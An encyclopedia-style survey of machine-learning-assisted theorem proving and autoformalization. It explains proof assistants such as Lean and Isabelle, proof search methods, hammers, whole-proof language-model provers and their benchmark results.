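# Machine-learning-assisted theorem proving and autoformalization

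## How does a computer check a proof?

Machine-learning-assisted theorem proving uses trained models to write mathematical proofs in a formal language, which is exact enough for a computer to check every step. Autoformalization automatically translates ordinary mathematics into such a language. Both depend on proof assistants, or interactive theorem provers, which *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes as software that checks each step of a proof against axioms and earlier results. The main ones are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (until recently called Coq). Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft Research to certify that programs were free of bugs, and mathematicians adopted it later. Lean contains no machine learning. It is a programming language with a checker, though people can use AI to write Lean code, as Rothgang (2026) tells newcomers in *Introduction to Mathlib*.

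Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, in prose that leaves out whatever a trained reader can supply. This usually works, but an omission can hide a gap. Even Euclid's proofs sometimes rested on unstated assumptions (Quanta Magazine, *In Math, Rigor Is Vital*, 2026). The first proposition of the *Elements*, for example, builds a triangle from the point where two circles cross, but none of Euclid's axioms guarantees that they cross. A program can't accept the crossing from the diagram as a human reader does, so it needs a language in which every symbol has one meaning and every inference applies a listed rule.

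### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In Lean, every expression, or term, has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, the natural numbers, and a function that squares natural numbers has the type Nat → Nat. Propositions are also types, and the terms of a proposition are its proofs. An implication P → Q is the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q. Given a proof f of P → Q and a proof p of P, the expression "f p" is a proof of Q, so modus ponens is function application. A proof that something exists is a pair. For example, a proof that some natural number has the square 4 consists of the number 2 and a proof that 2² = 4, which Lean can check by computing. A proof about all numbers is a function that takes any number and returns a proof for that number.

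Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the expected type. Compilers do a similar check when they reject a program that adds a number to a piece of text.

In Lean, a component called the kernel checks proofs. People seldom write long proof terms by hand. Instead, they write tactics, which are short commands that build the terms for them. The code behind the tactics is large and may well contain mistakes, but these don't affect correctness because the kernel still checks whatever the tactics produce. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of course notes, says that tens of thousands of lines outside the kernel could have bugs without endangering soundness. This design principle is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn.

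The proof checker in Peano Lab, a teaching prover for arithmetic, is only 234 lines long. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a failure in a sister program, where the tactic layer decided whether a proof was complete. Four defects together caused the program to report a finished proof of a formula it had not proved. The developers fixed this by adding a separate final check.

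Isabelle follows an older design, which comes from LCF, a system Robin Milner created in the 1970s. Milner used a programming language in which "theorem" is a protected data type. Only a handful of trusted functions, one for each rule of inference, can produce a value of that type, so any value that has it must have been derived by valid steps. The system therefore doesn't need to store the proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, regards Lean's stored proofs as a useless burden. An export of Lean's main library takes up 5.9 gigabytes in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The argument for keeping the proofs is that a second, independent program can recheck them, although in 2026 both Lean and one such checker accepted a false proof because of a kernel bug.

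### A proof, one tactic at a time

Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. Written with tactics, the proof looks like this:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2
  refine ⟨w1 + w2, ?_⟩
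  rw [hw1, hw2]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a number as even if it is twice some natural number b. In the theorem, the parentheses introduce two numbers and two hypotheses, h1 and h2, that the numbers are even. The conclusion follows the colon, and everything after ":= by" is the proof. At each point in the proof, Lean keeps a proof state, which consists of the goals still to be proved and the hypotheses available for each. The table omits the declarations that a, b, w1 and w2 are natural numbers.

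| After this tactic | Hypotheses | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | h1 : IsEven a; h2 : IsEven b | IsEven (a + b) |
| obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1 | hw1 : a = 2 * w1; h2 : IsEven b | IsEven (a + b) |
| obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2 | hw1 : a = 2 * w1; hw2 : b = 2 * w2 | IsEven (a + b) |
| refine ⟨w1 + w2, ?_⟩ | unchanged | a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2) |
| rw [hw1, hw2] | unchanged | 2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2) |
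| rw [Nat.mul_add] | | no goals left |

The two "obtain" lines unpack the hypotheses. Since a is even, there is a number w1 such that a is twice w1, and likewise a number w2 for b. "refine" supplies w1 + w2 as the number whose double is a + b, and the new goal is to prove that it works. "rw" rewrites the goal using an equation. The last line uses a library fact, that multiplication distributes over addition, to make both sides identical, and Lean then closes the goal. This proof has only one goal at a time, but a tactic can also split a goal. For example, "constructor" splits the goal "P and Q" into two, one for P and one for Q.

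A writer who cannot see how to finish a proof can put "sorry" in place of the last line. Lean then accepts the theorem, with a warning that the declaration uses sorry. The term that reaches the kernel contains a special axiom where the missing piece should be, and the command "#print axioms" lists that axiom for this theorem and every later one that relies on it. Anyone could "prove" 2 + 2 = 5 this way, so a finished proof must contain no sorry. The placeholder is useful for work in progress because the writer can lay out a long argument first and fill the gaps in any order.

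According to Lean's reference manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel cannot determine whether those axioms are consistent.

### Libraries, and why the work was slow

Every proof assistant has libraries of proved results, so users don't have to prove basic facts such as the distributive law again for each new theorem. Lean's library is Mathlib. In August 2026, Rothgang put it at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it has more than two million lines of code and covers most undergraduate and much graduate mathematics. Mathlib's maintainers run it as a single body of mathematics whose parts must fit together, whereas Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is a collection of separate entries. The archive's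 *Statistics* lists 1,024 entries, with about 325,400 lemmas and 5.4 million lines.

Rocq's mathematics is spread over many packages, and the Rocq package index lists 611. Rocq's best-known library, Mathematical Components, has only about 150,000 lines. Yet Rocq users have formalized the four colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result about finite groups, as *Growing Mathlib* (2025) notes.

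These figures are hard to compare. Mathlib's total includes lemmas that Lean generates automatically, such as the addition version of a result stated for multiplication, as contributors pointed out in a discussion that Huch started (2025, *Size of lean/mathlib*). A line of Isabelle may also contain a different amount of mathematics than a line of Lean.

People built most of this slowly, by hand. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week, even though the formal text is not that much longer. In *The "de Bruijn factor"*, Wiedijk compared compressed files of formal and informal versions of the same mathematics. The formal version was typically around four times the size of the informal one, though single examples ranged from less than half the size to almost nine times.

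Formalizing a proof takes time because the formalizer must spell out even obvious details and find the library's name for each fact. If the library lacks a fact, the formalizer has to prove it first. This is a bigger problem with research papers than with textbooks, because a single sentence in a paper may cite any published result. Sometimes it is less work to look for new mathematics. The paper *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team formalizing a theorem on sphere packing found a more direct argument for one part rather than formalize the technical results behind the original.

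Large projects took years. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about two dozen people ten years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem that Peter Scholze had asked others to verify, ran from December 2020 to July 2022. Some projects were quicker, such as one led by Terence Tao in 2023 that took three weeks.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points to OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, which the company formalized in Lean in 17 hours in September 2026. Cook assumes that a page of research is twenty times as hard as a page of a textbook and estimates that the same job would take 132,800 hours by hand. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the comparison is between elapsed machine time and human labour. But even without that factor, the old rule of thumb gives 6,640 hours,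 more than three working years for one person.

### What a learning system has to work with

To a machine-learning researcher, the table above looks like a record of a game in which the proof state is the position and a tactic is a move. Lean carries out the move and returns the next position, or an error if the tactic does not apply. The player wins when no goals are left. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats Lean this way in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making whatever earned a reward more likely.

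Designs differ over what counts as the position. NanoProof, a small open prover (Kripner and Straka, 2026), receives the list of open goals as its position. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the position is the text of the proof so far, and a move adds one tactic to the end.

The reward is exact, which is rare in machine learning. No human has to grade the answer, and persuasive wording does not raise the score. The reward is also all or nothing. In NanoProof, an attempt gets a reward only once every goal has a valid tactic. Shorter proofs then score better than longer ones, but an attempt that stops one step from the end scores no better than a meaningless one.

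A legal move can also be a bad one. In the example, a player could have proposed w1 * w2 in place of w1 + w2. Lean would have accepted the tactic and returned the goal a + b = 2 * (w1 * w2), which is false when a is 2 and b is 4, so nobody can prove it. The number of possible tactics is also unlimited, compared with a few dozen moves in a chess position, because a tactic may mention any theorem in the library or any expression the player writes.

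Language models make the choice in almost all recent systems. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Developers train it on a lot of text, adjusting the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. To write something, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Because the picks are random, the same question can get different answers on different attempts. Lean code is text, so a model can learn to write it as it learns to write English, but this procedure does not guarantee that the tokens it produces form a valid proof.

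The model and Lean are separate programs, and a third piece of software passes text between them. In NanoProof, Lean prints the current goals, and the model reads them and writes a tactic token by token. A Python interface sends the tactic to Lean and returns either the new goals or an error. If there is an error, the system discards the tactic. The interface can also go back to any earlier state and try a different tactic there. A more general AI agent can write a whole file, compile it, read the error messages and revise, as a human programmer would.

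The software that connects to Lean also needs checking. Kripner and Straka found that the tool connecting their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported each proof NanoProof found to a standalone Lean file and rechecked it.

All of this assumes that someone has already written the theorem in Lean. Translating mathematics into a formal statement is a separate task from proving that statement, and the kernel can check only the proof. Even "the sum of two even numbers is even" required a choice between natural numbers and integers. The textbook's version is about natural numbers, so it leaves out −2 and −4. A version for the integers would be a different theorem, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of either.

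A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one it translates. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Munoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026) warn their fellow mathematicians that a Lean certificate is no evidence of faithfulness. Autoformalization can cover statements alone or proofs as well. Taylor uses the term only when a model writes the Lean code with little human input, and uses "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements and leaves the proofs to the model.

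## How does a program search for a proof one step at a time?

If a prover tries 32 tactics at every proof state, there are about a thousand two-step attempts and about 10¹⁵ ten-step ones. At a hundredth of a second each, trying all the ten-step attempts would take more than 350,000 years. And 32 is a small sample of the possible tactics, since a tactic can name any fact in Mathlib. A stepwise prover therefore needs a way to judge which facts are worth trying on a goal and which unfinished proof is worth continuing.

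### Learned guidance before language models

Premise selection means picking from a library the few facts that are likely to help prove a given goal. It matters a lot for automatic provers such as E and Vampire, which search for a proof of the goal using the facts they are given. If they are given a whole library, the number of possible inferences grows explosively. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best combined tools had a success rate of about 40% on two large libraries, and that the rate would be at least 56% if the provers always received the right facts.

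The standard method at the time was k-nearest neighbours, which compared theorems by features that people had designed by hand. DeepMath replaced it with neural networks. One network turned the goal into a list of numbers, another did the same for a library fact, and a third estimated the probability that the fact would help. The prover E then tried the 16 top-ranked facts, the top 32, and so on up to 1,024. The test theorems came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and automatic provers had already proved them all. With 16 facts, the best combination of networks raised the success rate from 24.6% to 30.5%. With up to 1,024 facts, the gain was smaller, from 65.1% to 67.9%. All the methods together proved 80.9% of the theorems, so some rankings led to proofs of theorems that others missed.

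Researchers also used machine learning inside the automatic provers. E and Vampire assume that the goal is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) describes the main loop. The prover keeps one set of processed statements and another of unprocessed ones. In each round, it picks an unprocessed statement, combines it with all the processed ones and adds the results to the unprocessed set. That set can grow to millions, so the choice of which statement to process next matters a lot.

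Jakubův and Urban (2017), in *ENIGMA*, trained a simple classifier to make this choice in E. They collected the statements that E had picked in successful searches and labelled each one by whether the final proof used it. The classifier counted short patterns of symbols in a statement and predicted its label. E then preferred statements with a low weight:

weight = γ × length + (1 if the classifier predicts "useful", otherwise 10)

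The constant γ sets how much shortness counts. Scoring a statement took around ten microseconds, about as long as E took to generate one. E's original strategy solved 22 of 200 competition problems in algebra, and the best combination of that strategy with the classifier solved 41.

Other systems predicted tactics. *TacticToe* (2018) presented one for the proof assistant HOL4, and *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (2021) improved it with a neural network that estimated whether a goal was provable. *The Tactician (extended version)* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) described Tactician, a system for Rocq that learned from a user's earlier proofs and could suggest the next tactic or take over the proof. *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) reported that Tactician's first guess was right only 23.4% of the time.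 It still proved 39.3% of the lemmas in Rocq's standard library, because a search can recover from a wrong guess. Tactician and CoqHammer together proved 56.7%.

### One goal's path through a hammer

CoqHammer is a hammer, a tool that sends a goal from a proof assistant to automatic provers and brings back a proof. The first hammer was Isabelle's Sledgehammer, from 2006. Zhu, Clune and colleagues still consider it the most successful in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025). A user writes the outline of a proof and leaves the individual steps to the tool. In the example in *Thor* (2022), a person writes the intermediate claims in a proof that √2 is irrational, and Sledgehammer finds the facts that justify each one.

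*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) describes a recent hammer for Lean. Suppose the goal is that 12 is even, and the selected premises are that 12 is a multiple of 4 and that every multiple of 4 is even.

1. The hammer tries a few cheap methods inside Lean, such as applying a premise directly. A goal this easy might go no further.
2. It negates the goal. The task is now to derive a contradiction from the premises and "12 is not even".
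3. It translates everything into a simpler logic that Vampire can read. This can lose information, because Lean's types are more expressive. Vampire's logic also assumes that every type has at least one member, whereas Lean allows empty types, so the hammer has to deal with that case separately.
4. Vampire searches. It combines the two premises to get "12 is even", which contradicts the negated goal.
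5. The hammer rebuilds each of Vampire's steps as a small lemma in Lean and joins the lemmas into one proof, which the kernel checks.

This hammer proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems (49%) within ten seconds per theorem. Bodingbauer and Kovács supplied the facts used in the original human proofs, so the figure does not reflect the difficulty of premise selection. Zhu and colleagues worked on premise selection, and their hammer for Lean solved 21% more goals with a neural premise selector than with existing ones.

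### GPT-f and best-first search

Some proof steps need an expression that appears nowhere in the goal, so choosing among existing facts and tactics isn't always enough. For example, to prove 3 + 2 = 5 from the definitions of 4 and 5, a prover can show that both sides equal 4 + 1, but it must first come up with 4 + 1. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) expected that a language model could write such expressions. They built GPT-f at OpenAI for Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. Each step names a known theorem and gives the expressions to substitute for its variables.

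They trained the model on about three million proof steps from Metamath's library, so that it would write a suitable step when given a goal. The search worked as follows:

1. Put the theorem in a queue of open goals.
2. Take the goal with the highest score and sample 32 tactics for it from the model.
3. Have the checker apply them. Discard the invalid ones and add the subgoals from the others to the queue.
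4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is a complete proof or the search has expanded 128 goals.

In this best-first search, a goal's score is its cumulative log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to it. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search always continues the line of tactics with the highest overall probability under the model.

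The same procedure works in Lean. In the earlier proof that a + b is even, suppose the hypotheses are already unpacked, so that a = 2 * w1 and b = 2 * w2. The model proposes three steps, with probabilities invented for this example. It gives 0.5 to using w1 * w2 as the number whose double is a + b, 0.3 to using w1 + w2, which is correct, and 0.2 to a rewrite that Lean rejects. The search expands the starting state first and then continues as in the table.

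| Tactics leading to the state | Probability | Log-probability | Order of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| refine ⟨w1 * w2, ?_⟩ | 0.5 | −0.69 | second |
| refine ⟨w1 + w2, ?_⟩ | 0.3 | −1.20 | third |
| refine ⟨w1 * w2, ?_⟩, then rw [hw1, hw2] | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | −1.61 | never |
| refine ⟨w1 * w2, ?_⟩, then rw [hw1] | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | −2.30 | never |
| refine ⟨w1 + w2, ?_⟩, then rw [hw1, hw2] | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | −1.31 | fourth |

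The search tries the wrong number first because the model gives it a higher score. Neither continuation from there scores above 0.3, so the search switches to w1 + w2. The next rewrite on that branch is obvious, and its score of 0.27 is higher than the 0.20 remaining on the wrong branch. In the fourth expansion, the model generates "rw [Nat.mul_add]", which closes the goal.

Every further step multiplies the score by a number below one, so deep states tend to rank below shallow ones, and the search spreads out instead of following one idea to its end. The score also measures how likely the model was to write the tactics, not whether the remaining goal is provable. To address both problems, Polu and Sutskever trained the model to predict whether a search would prove a given goal. They used this value function to order the queue instead of the score.

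GPT-f proved 56.22% of the test theorems, against 21.16% for the best earlier system. On a separate validation set, a small model trained only on formal proofs proved about 29%. A larger model trained first on web pages, code and mathematics reached 42.56%, and two rounds of training with the value function raised this to 47.21%. Doubling the number of expansions per search then made almost no difference (47.29%), but increasing the number of separate attempts per theorem from 4 to 32 raised the rate to 56.50%.

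### Proofs that branch

When a tactic splits a goal, a proof has to close every subgoal. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an induction step. Best-first search handles goals one at a time and can jump between unrelated attempts. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a search built at Meta that instead selects a whole partial proof with all its open subgoals.

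They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play chess and Go. The original method judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, used a neural network's estimate instead, and so does HyperTree Proof Search. Each round has three phases:

1. **Selection.** Start from the theorem and choose a tactic for each goal, following all the subgoals it creates, until every branch ends in a solved or unexpanded goal.
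2. **Expansion.** For each unexpanded goal, sample tactics from the model and run them in the proof assistant.
3. **Back-propagation.** Estimate the value of each of these goals and pass the values back up to the theorem.

A goal's value is the estimated probability that the search can prove it. Solved goals get 1, and goals for which every sampled tactic has failed get 0. The critic, a second output of the network, estimates the values of all other goals. The value of a goal is the product of the values of its subgoals. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with values 0.9 and 0.1, the goal above them gets 0.09, because both subgoals must be proved. GPT-f's value function already multiplied values across subgoals created together, and HyperTree Proof Search carried the product up to the theorem.

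Multiplying assumes that the subgoals are independent, which isn't always true. One way to prove a ≤ c is to find some m with a ≤ m and m ≤ c. If the prover hasn't yet fixed m, a value that makes one subgoal easy may make the other impossible. Lample and colleagues therefore kept such subgoals together.

In the selection phase, the search picks the tactic t with the highest score for goal g. Without a correction for running several selections in parallel, the rule is:

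score(g, t) = Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t))

- Q(g, t) is the average value found in earlier rounds that used t on g. An untried tactic starts at 0.5.
- P(t | g) is the probability that the model gives to t when it sees g.
- N(g, t) is the number of earlier rounds that used t on g.
- N(g) is the total of these counts over all the tactics for g.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

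Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a goal nine times. On eight of those visits it tried the tactic to which the model assigned the highest probability, 0.6, and found an average value of 0.1. That tactic's score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3. Another tactic has probability 0.2, one visit and a value of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.6. The search picks the second tactic next. As visits accumulate, the scores depend less on the model's probabilities and more on the values the search has found.

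On unseen Metamath theorems, this search proved 61.2% with a model trained only on existing proofs, compared with 56.2% for GPT-f. After further training on proofs the search had found, it proved 72.4%. The often-quoted 82.6% is for theorems the system had attempted during training. The gain over GPT-f isn't due to the search method alone, because the two models also differed in architecture and training text. In a cleaner comparison, Lample and colleagues removed only the critic, and the success rate on test theorems fell from 57.4% to 52.2%.

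### Retrieval, and a fairer test

A language model that sees only the current goal relies on its training for the names of library facts, so it can't name a lemma added to the library last week. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) combined a language model with premise selection in a prover called ReProver. An encoder network turns the goal and each library fact into vectors, and the program retrieves the 100 facts whose vectors are closest in direction to the goal's. The model receives the goal and as many of these facts as fit in its input, then writes a tactic. The program uses best-first search over these tactics to look for a complete proof.

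Two refinements made retrieval more accurate. ReProver searches only the facts the theorem is allowed to use, those earlier in the same file or in imported files. This cuts the candidates from 130,262 to about 33,000 on average. The encoder was also trained to distinguish the right fact from others in the same file, which are the easiest to confuse with it.

ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems, and the same design without retrieval proved 47.6%. But these figures come from a random division of Mathlib into training and test theorems, and Yang and colleagues showed that such a division overstates a prover's ability. Mathlib often states several variants of a result in a row. Two neighbouring lemmas about quaternions, for example, have the same one-line proof. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can copy the proof it saw in training.

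Yang and colleagues therefore divided the proofs a second way, so that every test proof uses at least one fact that no training proof used. ReProver's score fell to 26.3%, and the version without retrieval fell to 23.2%. Retrieval raised the score by three or four percentage points on either test, while switching to the second test lowered it by about 25. Earlier papers had mostly used random divisions, so their success rates probably overstate how well those provers would have performed on new mathematics.

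### Where stepwise search breaks, and where it survives

All these gains are history, measured against baselines that nobody would use today. Stepwise search remains in use, but it has two persistent problems.

Searching for a proof one step at a time takes a lot of computation because the prover calls the checker for every tactic, whereas a program that writes a whole proof at once calls it once per attempt. In their Lean experiments, Lample and colleagues ran 200 copies of the prover, each with 48 processor cores for Lean alone. Many of the calls are wasted. Kripner and Straka found that in a typical run of NanoProof, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path. The model also proposed the same tactic more than once at 32% of the states, which left fewer options to explore.

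The second is planning. A stepwise prover picks a tactic for the goal in front of it, and the search rule doesn't require an overall plan. More searching does little to make up for this. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a small stepwise prover on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, with 32 attempts per problem. It solved 188 of the 244 test problems with up to 512 rounds of tree search per attempt, and 195 when that limit was sixteen times as high. A plan from outside seems to help more. Kripner and Straka report that BFS-Prover-V2, a stepwise prover that uses best-first search, went from 86.1% to 95.1% on miniF2F when a general-purpose language model planned for it.

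AlphaProof, NanoProof and a prover trained by Wang and colleagues all use Monte Carlo tree search. Wang and colleagues' prover uses a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Its values estimate how many steps remain, and when a goal splits, the search uses the value of the hardest open subgoal instead of multiplying the subgoals' values. The prover solved 79.9% of the miniF2F problems, compared with 76.6% for a model of the same size that writes whole proofs. Both figures allow 32 attempts, but one attempt by the stepwise prover can include 8,192 rounds of search, so the comparison doesn't show that search is the better use of computing power. Premise selection also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the neural selector with rule-based ones, the score fell to 75.8% with one and 67.6% with another.

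Training also made each step larger. On problems that the prover could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. The training objective counted tactics but not their running time, so the model learned to fit more of the proof into each one. It also stated intermediate claims more often. Both changes made it more like programs that write whole proofs.

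Programs that write whole proofs now score higher than programs that search one step at a time. Kripner and Straka acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't make search obsolete, because whole-proof systems benefit directly from very large general-purpose language models. They consider it an open question whether search with a small model can compete with whole-proof systems given the same amount of computing power.

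## How do language models write whole proofs?

In whole-proof generation, a language model reads a theorem and writes a complete formal proof before the checker runs. Each attempt takes only one call to the checker, and the model can plan further ahead, for example by stating an intermediate claim in line 3 that it will use in line 20.

When a model writes a whole proof at once, one wrong line spoils the attempt. Suppose each line is right nine times out of ten, independently of the others. A ten-line proof then succeeds about 35% of the time, so 32 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. A fifty-line proof succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so 32 attempts give only a 15% chance. A stepwise prover with the same error rate would discard the bad tactic and sample another.

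The model also writes without seeing the proof state. In the even-number proof, the line "rw [hw1, hw2]" does not show what the goal becomes, so the model has to work that out before writing the next line. Isabelle's proof language makes this easier because it is designed to be readable without running the program.

### Baldur and the use of error messages

In *Baldur* (2023), Emily First, Talia Ringer and colleagues trained a language model to write whole Isabelle proofs. With 64 attempts per theorem, the 8-billion-parameter version proved 40.7% of 6,336 test theorems. An earlier prover, which searched for proofs step by step, had reached 39.0%. Excluding proof checking, Baldur took about 35 seconds per theorem, compared with 216 seconds for the stepwise prover on the same hardware. The stepwise prover used a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the search.

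One of the theorems states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum of many terms gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets of terms separately and uses induction for the finite ones. In one attempt, Baldur started an induction without separating the two cases, and Isabelle could not determine which induction rule to use. In another, Baldur named a rule that covers both cases and completed the proof in two lines. Sledgehammer can't prove this theorem by default because it doesn't do induction.

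The Baldur team also trained a repair model, which received the theorem, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message. A mixture of fresh attempts and repairs proved 36.3% of the theorems, compared with 34.8% for 16 fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. A repair model that was not given the error message did no better than fresh attempts, so the gain came from the message. The gain was small, perhaps because Isabelle reports only the first error, typically in the opening lines, and the model had few training examples of fixing later ones.

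Adding the preceding lines of the file to the model's input helped more, raising the success rate from 40.7% to 47.5%. In three of the five cases that First and colleagues inspected, the model had copied and adapted a nearby proof. This is useful to someone extending an existing library, but the same kind of overlap between proofs made random test splits too easy in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

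Thor, which combines stepwise search with Sledgehammer, still proved more theorems than Baldur, 57.0% of the total. Together the two proved 65.7%, so each proved many theorems that the other did not.

### Draft, sketch, prove

Baldur had to write every detail itself, including routine algebra that a hammer can do. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, had already tried dividing the work:

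1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof.
2. **Sketch.** A language model turns it into a proof sketch, a formal outline that states the intermediate claims and leaves their proofs as gaps.
3. **Prove.** For each gap, an automatic prover tries eleven common tactics and then Sledgehammer.

One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The table shows the informal argument beside the sketch, omitting one line that only rewrites a square as a product.

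| Informal proof | Claim in the Isabelle sketch |
|---|---|
| It is enough to show that the difference is never negative | 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 |
| Complete the square | (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² |
| A square is never negative | 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² |
| Multiply by 28 | 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28 · (5/28)² |
| Simplify | 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28 |
| 25/28 is less than 1 | the claim in the first row follows |

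The creative step is to pick 5/28. Once the sketch contains that number, each gap is a short piece of algebra. If the automatic prover fills every gap, Isabelle checks the assembled proof; otherwise, the attempt fails.

On the miniF2F test problems, the automatic prover alone solved 20.9%. It solved 39.3% with sketches based on human informal proofs, and 38.9% with sketches based on drafts from the largest language model. The baseline ran the prover once per problem, while the full method used 100 sketches per problem, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

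Jiang and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Without informal proofs, the sketches still raised the score to 34.0%, so the sketches account for more of the gain than the informal proofs do. When the language model had to write complete proofs with no automatic prover to fill gaps, the score fell to 30.3%.

A valid formal proof does not show that the informal draft it came from was correct. Jiang and colleagues read 50 model-written drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found errors in 21 of them. In 13 of the 21, the automatic prover had found a proof mostly on its own, and in the other eight, the sketching model had skipped or corrected the faulty steps.

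Varying the drafts also helped. With 200 sketches per problem, varied drafts from a model led to 209 proofs across the whole benchmark, compared with 203 when all the sketches for a problem came from the same human proof. The system proved one Olympiad problem from a model's draft but not from the human solution. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the human solution left gaps too large for the automatic prover to fill.

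### The provers of 2025

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) kept the sketch but replaced the hammer with another language model. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, reasoned about a problem in ordinary language and wrote a Lean outline in which each intermediate claim ended in `sorry`. A model with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove the claims one at a time, with the earlier claims available as hypotheses. When it proved them all, the pieces made a complete proof.

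Ren and colleagues used these proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, to train a single model that plans and writes the whole proof. Its proofs often departed from the plan it had just written, so early in training the researchers penalized proofs that left out the planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy on theorems that need many steps.

The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems when it reasoned in ordinary language before writing Lean, and 73.8% when it wrote the Lean proof directly. Both figures are pass@32, the share of problems for which the checker accepts at least one of 32 attempts.

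Reasoning increased the average output from about 760 tokens to about 6,750. More attempts did not close the gap for the direct mode, which reached only 78.3% with 8,192 attempts, despite generating nearly thirty times as much text as the reasoning mode did with 32. The reasoning mode also had an extra round of training, which may explain part of its lead.

Ren and colleagues' figures also allow a rough comparison with stepwise search. BFS-Prover, a stepwise system with 7 billion parameters, solved 70.8% of the problems with a budget of about 2.5 million sampled steps per problem. The DeepSeek model of the same size solved 75.6% with 32 whole-proof attempts per problem. The two systems were trained differently, so these results are only indirect evidence of which method is better.

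Kimina-Prover, a whole-proof model from the same months, also generates reasoning before writing a proof. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers worked in the opposite direction, starting from finished formal proofs and having general-purpose models write reasoning that could have led to them. Its 72-billion-parameter version solved 68.9% of problems with 32 attempts at each and 80.7% with 8,192.

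*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) revived Baldur's idea of repair, using one model trained both to write proofs and to revise them when Lean reports errors. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that self-correction raised this to 90.4%, a gain equal to about a fifth of the problems left unsolved. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6%, more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so size was not the main limit on this benchmark. The paper credits changes in training as well as self-correction.

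Other systems separated planning from detail more sharply. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) places Hilbert and Harmonic's Aristotle in this group. Hilbert breaks a theorem down recursively using informal reasoning. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Aristotle combines informal reasoning, a model trained for proof search, and Monte Carlo tree search. Such systems still use stepwise search, but on goals that a planner has already made smaller. The nine points that Draft, Sketch, and Prove lost without its automatic prover support this division of labour, though the language model in that test was far weaker than current ones.

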